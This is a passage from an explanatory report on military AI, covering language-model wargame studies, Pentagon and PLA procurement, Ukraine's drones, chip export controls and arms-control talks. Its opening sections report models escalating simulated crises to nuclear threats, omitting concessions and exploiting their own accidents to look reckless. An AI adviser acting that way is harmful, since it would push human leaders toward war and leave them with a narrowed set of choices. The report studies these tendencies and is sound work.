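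Results also vary between models. Claude 2 was among the least aggressive models in 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4 threatened to destroy cities in most of its games against other models and itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come from the same company, yet their average answers to Chupilkin's Ukraine-like scenario were 2 and 33. A ministry that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini to save money could unintentionally get much more warlike advice.

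Wording also affects how the models behave. Payne cites a study of a simulated US-Chinese crisis in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Rivera and colleagues think specific instructions could have made their agents either safer or more dangerous. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) is about limiting the models' tendency to escalate.

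### AI advisers in a real crisis

The experiments are more useful as tests of the models than as evidence of how human leaders would act. If a government uses a language model for advice, the model's tendencies matter even if no human leader shares them.

Speed is the most obvious danger. When Claude played itself, the crisis became nuclear on the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Officials who took a day over each turn would have three days to telephone the other side before the fourth, but only three hours if they approved AI-drafted responses within an hour. Rivera and colleagues warn that people faced with more information than they can absorb may approve such proposals with little thought. The model would then in effect be making the decision, even though a human signed each order.

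An adviser can also narrow the choice by leaving options out. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. None of the models in Payne's games made even a symbolic concession, so a president who relied on them for a list of options might not find a concession on it.

Accidents would be harder to contain if each side relied on a model to interpret the other. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. Some models then treated their own accident as an advantage, reasoning that it would make them look reckless to the opponent. A human leader might prefer to admit the mistake, but would need to learn of it before the next move to do so.

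These dangers exist in any world order, though they would affect different countries. Under American or Chinese dominance, the weaker power's AI adviser would be the one working against a deadline. With several great powers, each adviser would have to predict the actions of several opponents, whose own advisers might run on different models. GPT-5.2 predicted less aggression than its opponents showed, which leaves a country open to surprise. Gemini predicted more, which can provoke a fight with a country that was holding back.

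Governments can test models for such errors before a crisis. Payne recommends testing them under different time pressures, because GPT-5.2 seemed safe only in games without a deadline. A useful test would also include an accident by the opponent and a situation in which conceding is the best move.

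## What militaries are buying and using

Armed forces already use language models in operations. According to Segal, American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran while the Pentagon was blacklisting its developer. Russia and Ukraine launch thousands of drones at each other every week, some of which steer themselves for the last part of the flight. Governments' purchases, official statements and combat use show which world order they act as if they live in, but are weaker evidence of their motives.

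### Who has what

How many powers there are depends on what one counts.

| | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power installed since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Usable nuclear warheads, January 2026 | 38% | 6% | 56% (Russia alone 45%) |
| Exports of major arms, 2021–25 | 42% | 6% | 52% |
| Military spending, 2025 | 33% | 12% | 55% |

The computing figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by an independent research group, and the others from SIPRI (2026).

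Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared national shares converts each row into an equivalent number of equal powers. Two equal countries give 2, five give 5, and tiny shares barely affect the result. This measure gives a little under two powers in computing, about three in nuclear warheads, about five in arms exports and about seven in military spending. The computing figure makes China look stronger than it is, because the United States' 72 percent share would give 1.9 even if every other country's share were tiny. The United States has seven times China's share and is close to being the only power in computing.

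The United States and China are more closely matched in frontier models, and no other country comes close to either. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Both findings can be right, since a small difference in score may take months to close. The Next Web (2026) reports that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, although private investors put 23 times as much money into American AI as into Chinese AI.

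The United States and China both depend on Taiwan for chips. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war over Taiwan would therefore hurt both countries, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

Weapons that use AI have many producers. A drone needs a small computer, a camera and an airframe, which dozens of countries can buy or build. The software is also widely available. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. An army without an AI laboratory can therefore run a fairly recent model on its own machines, though it still needs chips, data and people who can make the model useful.

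### The American programme

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told American commanders to move quickly on AI, even though the United States has almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argued that a healthy lead would leave room for caution.

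Hegseth wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. He lists testing and certification among the things that slow AI down.

The strategy sets up seven projects. "Agent Network" is to build AI agents that help commanders with tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. "Open Arsenal" is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours. "Swarm Forge" pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting, and GenAI.mil offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff.

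The budget request came in April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from $225.9 million, an increase of about 240 times. The Cipher Brief points out that this is more than the request for the whole Marine Corps. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives a slightly lower total, $53.6 billion, and breaks it down:

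| Purpose | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Machines that work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Only the fourth row is clearly about AI. Much of the rest would pay for aircraft, boats, jammers and transport, some with sophisticated software and some with hardly any.

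Congress also has to approve the money. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion defence request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass a budget bill. In October Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation to build autonomous weapons, and Oliverio could not establish whether this was the same money. Hegseth promised hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones within the year and millions later.

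In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. DroneXL (2026) cites a review which concluded that the programme had apparently fielded only hundreds, although the exact number is secret. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the autonomous warfare group as Replicator's successor.

Hegseth has since proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters under a four-star officer, to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is due to begin work by October 2027. The command needs legislation, though the officials setting it up wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

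### A company that said no

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), in a later dispute over the terms, Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". In his strategy, Hegseth had already ordered officials to put that phrase into every AI services contract within 180 days.

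The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. A week later the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one.

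By then the armed forces relied on the product. The Congressional Research Service also cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic then asked the Pentagon how it was using the models.

The government could not make Anthropic agree, but it could punish the company and turn to a competitor. OpenAI accepted the clause on lawful purposes. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), OpenAI reportedly won its own safeguards, including a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may therefore have conceded to OpenAI much of what it refused Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check because the contract is secret.

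Washington therefore has less control over its AI companies than you might expect from the number of American models and chips, but more than Anthropic hoped. The government has the most leverage when several companies can supply similar models. If one company pulled far ahead, as in "The New '90s", blacklisting it would mean giving up the lead.

Allies have a separate complaint. Neither company's terms, the Oxford comment notes, prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners.

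### What China shows and what it buys

The PLA publishes no comparable strategy or budget for AI, so outsiders have to rely on parades, contract notices and American intelligence.

At the parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, very large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. Their appearance does not prove that they can find targets by themselves or that the PLA has bought more than a few.

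Contract notices are better evidence. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. Large state-owned defence groups were the leading suppliers, but of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were companies with no declared state ownership. Military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of speeding civilian technology to the armed forces, was supposed to bring in such companies. Although a Chinese company could hardly sue the PLA over how it used the company's model, their involvement makes the contrast between American private enterprise and Chinese central direction less sharp than Şahin suggests.

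Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. The state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. No officer could check assessments at that rate, and the system's speed does not show that they were accurate. Reuters could not confirm that the PLA had put these systems into service.

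Outsiders know more about China's nuclear forces. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, with perhaps 34 of them on missiles or at bases with operational forces. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. American intelligence thinks China's satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre in three to four minutes, which would let China launch on warning.

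Kristensen and Korda say AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems around the world. Analysts assume it mostly handles maintenance, training and routine monitoring rather than targeting or launch decisions, but secrecy makes this hard to verify.

### Ukraine and Russia

The most thoroughly tested military AI is cheap software that guides small attack drones to their targets. A pilot typically steers such a drone by video, and jamming often cuts the link just before impact. The software locks onto the target and can finish the attack without the pilot. In a 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar reported that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls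 from almost seven to 1.3.

If those figures hold up, a defender could inflict the same losses with a fifth as many drones, which should strengthen conventional deterrence. But the figures are optimistic, because they come largely from people who develop or use the technology, and because Russia can adapt. AI-guided drones were also still rare in 2024, making up about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought. Most of the drone war was therefore fought with mass-produced, remotely controlled drones, so it is a mistake to call all of it AI warfare.

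Russia has also sought large numbers of drones. The Ukrainian air force counted 810 Russian drones in one night in September 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence examined the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it says can choose targets by itself, and found an American Nvidia computer on a Chinese circuit board.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several airbases deep inside Russia with more than 100 drones that it had smuggled into the country. SIPRI says the attack, Operation Spider's Web, reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine's security service said that drones which lost their signal switched to AI navigation. A state without nuclear weapons had carried out a small counterforce attack on the largest nuclear power, and Russia dispersed its bombers but did not respond with nuclear weapons. This restraint is not very surprising,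 because Russia could still retaliate with its missiles and submarines. The case therefore cannot show what a government would do if an attack endangered those too.

### India, Pakistan, Israel, Turkey and Europe

A few weeks before Spider's Web, India and Pakistan fought for four days. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones, some of them apparently Turkish, against 36 places in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 of India's Israeli-made Harops, drones that circle over an area and can dive on radars by themselves. Both governments had reason to exaggerate. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that India attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Harops have existed for well over a decade, so the fighting tested imported drones more than new AI.

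Israel has the best-documented use of AI to select people as targets. In 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted Israeli intelligence officers on Lavender, a program that marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike and knew the program was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts cross-checked. The officers were anonymous, but several described the same practice.

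Israel also relies on American companies. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of its services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Like Anthropic, Microsoft limited what a military could do with its technology, and a foreign government has even less power than the Pentagon to force a supplier to keep serving it.

Turkey exports weapons that larger powers used to monopolise. The drone maker Baykar earned $1.8 billion from exports in 2024 and has sold its TB2 drone to more than 30 countries. In a test in November 2025, its uncrewed fighter, the Kızılelma, shot down a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile.

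European governments are spending more but still buy much of their military AI from America. SIPRI found that military spending in Europe rose by 14 percent in 2025, and by 24 percent in Germany. The German company Helsing agreed to supply Ukraine with 6,000 AI-equipped attack drones, after an order for 4,000 of another type. But NATO bought from the American company Palantir its AI system for combining battlefield data. Kristensen and Korda note that Britain and France are working together on military AI and coordinating their nuclear forces, partly because they doubt American commitments.

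America's allies thus behave much as Wohlforth's theory of a single great power predicts, buying from the leader and adding systems of their own. China and Russia instead build their own forces against the United States. Turkey and Israel sell to customers whom no great power controls, and no country yet behaves as though China dominated the world.

### Controls on chips and software

Washington tries to preserve its lead by restricting which AI chips China can buy. Huawei already produces only a tiny fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia does, and Epoch AI thinks that fraction could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

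Smugglers still get chips into China despite the controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power. One route seems to run through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

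Washington now allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which further weakens its export controls. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that the United States was "essentially equipping its leading strategic competitor". Chinese customs officers at first blocked the chips, according to press reports. Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei's market, or to appear less eager for the chips than it was. By the time of the block, Epoch AI had found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, at least on paper.

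Chip export controls do little to limit drones. They target the large chips that train and run frontier models, while the computer in the V2U drone is a small commercial product. The controls can therefore keep China behind in computing power without slowing the spread of drones.

SIPRI reports that China has also tightened export controls on critical materials since 2020, and that several of the largest arms companies regard this as a major risk. On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app, and that it exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in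 advance until a final list takes effect.

These exemptions leave today's open models available. The draft would matter more if Chinese companies, fearing delays or refusals, stopped publishing their best new models. Countries such as India and Turkey would then lose a cheap alternative to American AI, and would have to either rent Chinese models or buy American ones, knowing that the supplier's government could switch them off. Although the United States and China aim their controls at each other, both sets of controls would push the world towards two camps.

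### Is this an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition over AI was not an arms race. He described AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, rather than a weapon, and wrote that countries compete over how well they adopt it. He used industrialisation as a precedent. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 percent in Russia, and military power followed the same pattern.

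In the full article, in the *Texas National Security Review*, Scharre also argued that military spending on AI was far too low to qualify as an arms race, which scholars usually define as rapid, competitive growth in military spending or forces. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget.

The 2027 request weakens that argument, though how much depends on what counts as AI. The full $53.6 billion is 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion request, five times Scharre's share, but the $4.5 billion for machines that work together is only 0.3 percent. Total military spending in 2025 did not look like a race between the United States and China either. SIPRI found that China's spending rose by 7.4 percent after inflation while America's fell by 7.5 percent, mainly because Washington cut military aid to other countries. If Congress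 approved the full 2027 request, American spending would grow rapidly, by about 42 percent.

In his strategy for the Pentagon, Hegseth refers to "the AI arms race" and predicts that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future". SIPRI describes an arms race between drones and the defences against them. Its director, Karim Haggag, sees a wider cycle among the great powers that amounts to a security dilemma, though he doesn't use the term.

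An arms race also requires each side to be reacting to the other. Purchases alone usually can't show this, because the same purchase is consistent with more than one motive.

| Observed | One possible motive | Another |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon asks for 240 times as much for autonomous warfare | Deterring a Chinese invasion of Taiwan | Copying what worked in Ukraine |
| The PLA seeks DeepSeek models | Matching American AI | Making up for officers with little combat experience |
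| China builds missile warning systems | Protecting its ability to retaliate | Gaining freedom to fight a conventional war |
| Washington allows H200 sales | Keeping China dependent on American chips | Earning money for American companies |
| Beijing drafts controls on AI exports | Keeping technology from rivals | Gaining something to bargain with |

Hegseth's strategy refers to "adversaries" without naming China, though its classified annexes may. The Pentagon was more explicit about China with Replicator, which it designed mainly for use in the Pacific. The evidence that China reacts to American military AI is stronger over decades than over months. The PLA spent years studying American plans for autonomy, but no public document shows it raising an AI budget in response to an American one.

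Russia and Ukraine are in an arms race by any definition. Each produces drones as fast as it can and changes its designs within weeks of a change by the other. The evidence suggests that the United States and China are competing to adopt military AI quickly, and that the United States plans a large build-up whose funding is uncertain. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* suggests that shortages and government policy have led Chinese developers to pursue different kinds of progress from their American counterparts.

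Scharre did not think that avoiding the word "race" would make the competition safe. He warned in 2021 that governments could cut corners on testing and field AI that caused accidents merely because they believed they were in a race. Under Hegseth's rule, testers have 30 days to evaluate new models.

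## Treaties, votes and opinion surveys

Governments that fear a race in military AI can agree to limit it. Since 2023 they have endorsed several texts on the subject, none of them legally binding. This period is too short for comparing world orders, but it shows what the strongest states will accept. Nuclear diplomacy provides a longer record.

### What governments signed

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on military AI called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Fewer governments endorsed the latest summit's text than endorsed either of the first two.

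| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | about 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | No | No |

The first text required little. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes its prediction that AI "will drastically impact the future of military operations". The Seoul text more specifically called for human control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, 50 of the 85 governments present declined to sign a list of 20 principles. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

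The United Nations General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they put each government's position on record. In December 2023, 152 states voted in favour and four against. The United States supported the resolution, Russia and India opposed it, and China abstained. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a similar resolution in November 2025, 156 states were in favour and five against, with the United States joining Russia in opposition. In the latest vote, in October 2026, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

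In 2025 the same committee also backed a call for human control over AI in nuclear command systems, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, although Washington had already promised to keep humans in control of its own nuclear weapons.

The United States voted yes in 2023 and no in 2025. The president changed between the two votes, but the balance of power hardly did, so polarity cannot explain the reversal. It may better explain why the United States continued to oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, as it had under the Biden administration.

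### Washington, Beijing and Moscow

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. It required little of them, because neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine. The statement has no means of verification, and it doesn't cover software that detects an attack or recommends a response, so a president who approved an AI system's advice within a minute would still be complying. A country that feared losing its leaders and communications at the start of a war would find the pledge hardest to keep.

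New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, the day the A Coruña summit ended. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump let the treaty lapse and said he wanted a new and better one. He has also wanted China to join nuclear talks, which Beijing refuses to do while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

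China's rise as a third nuclear power made a two-power treaty harder to replace, which is consistent with the arithmetic of three-way parity. But China's build-up was only part of the problem, since Russia had stopped carrying out its obligations because of the war in Ukraine.

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in late 2026. After their September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

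The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. If Bessent's account is right, the promise covers far more than the one made in Lima, since armies make thousands of decisions a day about targets, supplies and movements. But without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken it.

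### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, and left open whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that by September 2025, 42 states thought the draft good enough to start negotiations, and that more than 70 did a year later. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

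The next step was a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Fifty states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had asked the conference for a strict mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of talks in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, adds that Israel was among the states opposing a timetable and that Britain did not back the fifty states' request.

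Any party can block a decision at these conferences. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, objectors had put its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.
3. On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define.
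4. During the night, this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.
6. By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write a text, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names Russia, which made the last objections. Both accounts may be fair, because the United States did not need to use its veto while Russia was using one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already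 cover these weapons.

Løvold sees the outcome as a victory for the two objectors. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward". His view has some merit, since the experts' earlier task was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the experts must still proceed by consensus, so the same states can block them again.

### Would a dominant state bind itself?

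A dominant state can enforce limits on others. The United States already does this to some extent by deciding who may buy advanced chips. But a dominant state has the least to gain from limiting itself, and its rivals distrust rules it has written.

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to see AI proposals that lock in one country's lead the same way.

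A leader could try to make such rules attractive. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a proposal in which member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and jointly keep chips from states that stayed out. Poorer countries might well accept these terms. China, which wants its own chips and models, would probably see them as a more polite version of the present controls.

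Still, dominant states sometimes accept limits. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, at the height of its power, and finished destroying its stockpile in 2023. It lost little by giving up poison gas because it had the world's best conventional forces. In 1997 it refused to join the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which its commanders wanted for the defence of South Korea. If this pattern holds, an American-led order could produce a ban on weapons the United States does not need, such as drones that hunt people by ethnicity, but probably not on the AI that keeps it ahead.

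China's record suggests similar behaviour. It has said since 2018 that it favours banning fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that cannot be switched off and can learn beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a Chinese-led order might have a treaty sooner and give up little by signing it.

### Why two powers can bargain

A treaty between two powers needs only their consent, and each can punish the other for cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the important nuclear limits bilaterally. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues also credit the superpowers' mutual vulnerability for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because by then both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no comparable treaty on AI until the major powers agree on what stability in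 AI would mean.

During the Cold War, having only two superpowers was not enough by itself to produce arms control. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, but the first treaty limiting the superpowers' long-range missiles came in 1972, after they had gone through the Cuban missile crisis and built forces that could survive an attack. If AI follows the same course, the United States and China may reach a serious agreement only after a frightening crisis, and an AI crisis could leave less time for learning.

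States would also have to verify compliance with a treaty on military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No instrument can do this for AI. Two drones that look identical may run different software, and an operator can change the software after the inspectors leave. Researchers who try to read a model's workings cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

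Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, think it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits. The incident channel announced in September 2026 is one example. Such a channel would help most after an accident, when a government has to convince its rival that a drone's attack was unintended.

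### Why more powers make verification harder

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says a verified halt to dangerous AI development would require governments to ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. He thinks the United States and China could plausibly build such a system together, each bringing in its allies.

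That would be harder if more countries developed advanced AI, because each would have to be satisfied. It would also be harder if states became less clearly aligned with Washington or Beijing, because the two powers could no longer secure their allies' consent. India, for example, would have little reason to open its data centres to inspection just because two other countries had agreed that it should. In RAND's "Corked Bottle", patchy checks undermine even a treaty between two powers.

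Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a model could need between one-ninth and one-3,600th as much, so a computing limit set today would soon permit systems it was meant to prevent. The limit would need regular updates, which a conference could not make if it took a decade to choose between the words "negotiate" and "elaborate".

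Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, and he relies more on reasoning than on past treaties. He also considers limits on developing AI, not on using it in weapons. Checking a ban on drones that attack people without human approval would not require counting chips, though it would be difficult for other reasons. His nuclear precedent is encouraging because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust, but it involved only two powers.

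The voting rule can matter as much as the number of powers. Suppose each participant has an independent 1 percent chance of blocking an agreement. Two states would agree 98 percent of the time and five states 95 percent, but the 128 parties to the Geneva convention would agree only 28 percent of the time. Real vetoes are less random, since small states seldom hold out alone and the leading objectors in Geneva were the two largest nuclear powers.

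### Coalitions without the leaders

States that cannot persuade the great powers to join a treaty can go ahead without them. Canada did this with the 1997 mine treaty and Norway with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, both after negotiations under the Geneva convention had failed to produce a ban. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The coalition for rules on autonomous weapons is large enough to try the same. According to JURIST, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement.

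A multipolar world should favor such coalitions, because middle powers have more room to act independently. Even governments that don't join a treaty may change their behavior in response. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it greatly reduced its use of them afterward, although it later supplied some to Ukraine.

These treaties are weakest where a member fears a non-member. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty because Russia, their neighbour, was not bound by it. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would put them in the same position, and Ukraine in a worse one. It could slow the spread of such weapons in Latin America or Africa, but it would do little along the borders where great powers are most likely to fight.

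### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a smaller group that includes the leaders. In the volume from Perry World House and RAND, they argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, so that rivals could monitor military systems without inspecting everything else. Members would agree on common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved systems and help with compliance costs, and because companies that stayed out could lose access to profitable markets.

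The proposal suits a world led by few countries and companies, because a cartel is harder to hold together the more members it has. It also gives companies a role that an ordinary treaty would not. Natorski found that states still make the decisions in international AI talks, even when companies and campaigners take part.

The Pentagon and the PLA are both buying commercial AI, so current policy is moving away from separate military hardware, which would slow them down. Watermarks are also weak because a state planning a surprise could leave them out. A cartel does not control outsiders, who can download open models.

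### What the public thinks

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked whether voters would stand in the way of military AI. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defensive system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The researchers registered their hypotheses before the survey began.

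The autonomous defensive system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. An offensive system might well have scored lower.

Jungherr and colleagues then estimated how support for the six uses together varied with other attitudes, controlling for age, gender, education and country. The last column shows each effect multiplied by six, the distance from the lowest answer to the highest.

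| Attitude, from 1 to 7 | Change in support per point | Lowest to highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 | +2.7 |
| Military force can be justified | +0.17 | +1.0 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 | +0.6 |
| AI is dangerous to society | +0.10 | +0.6 |
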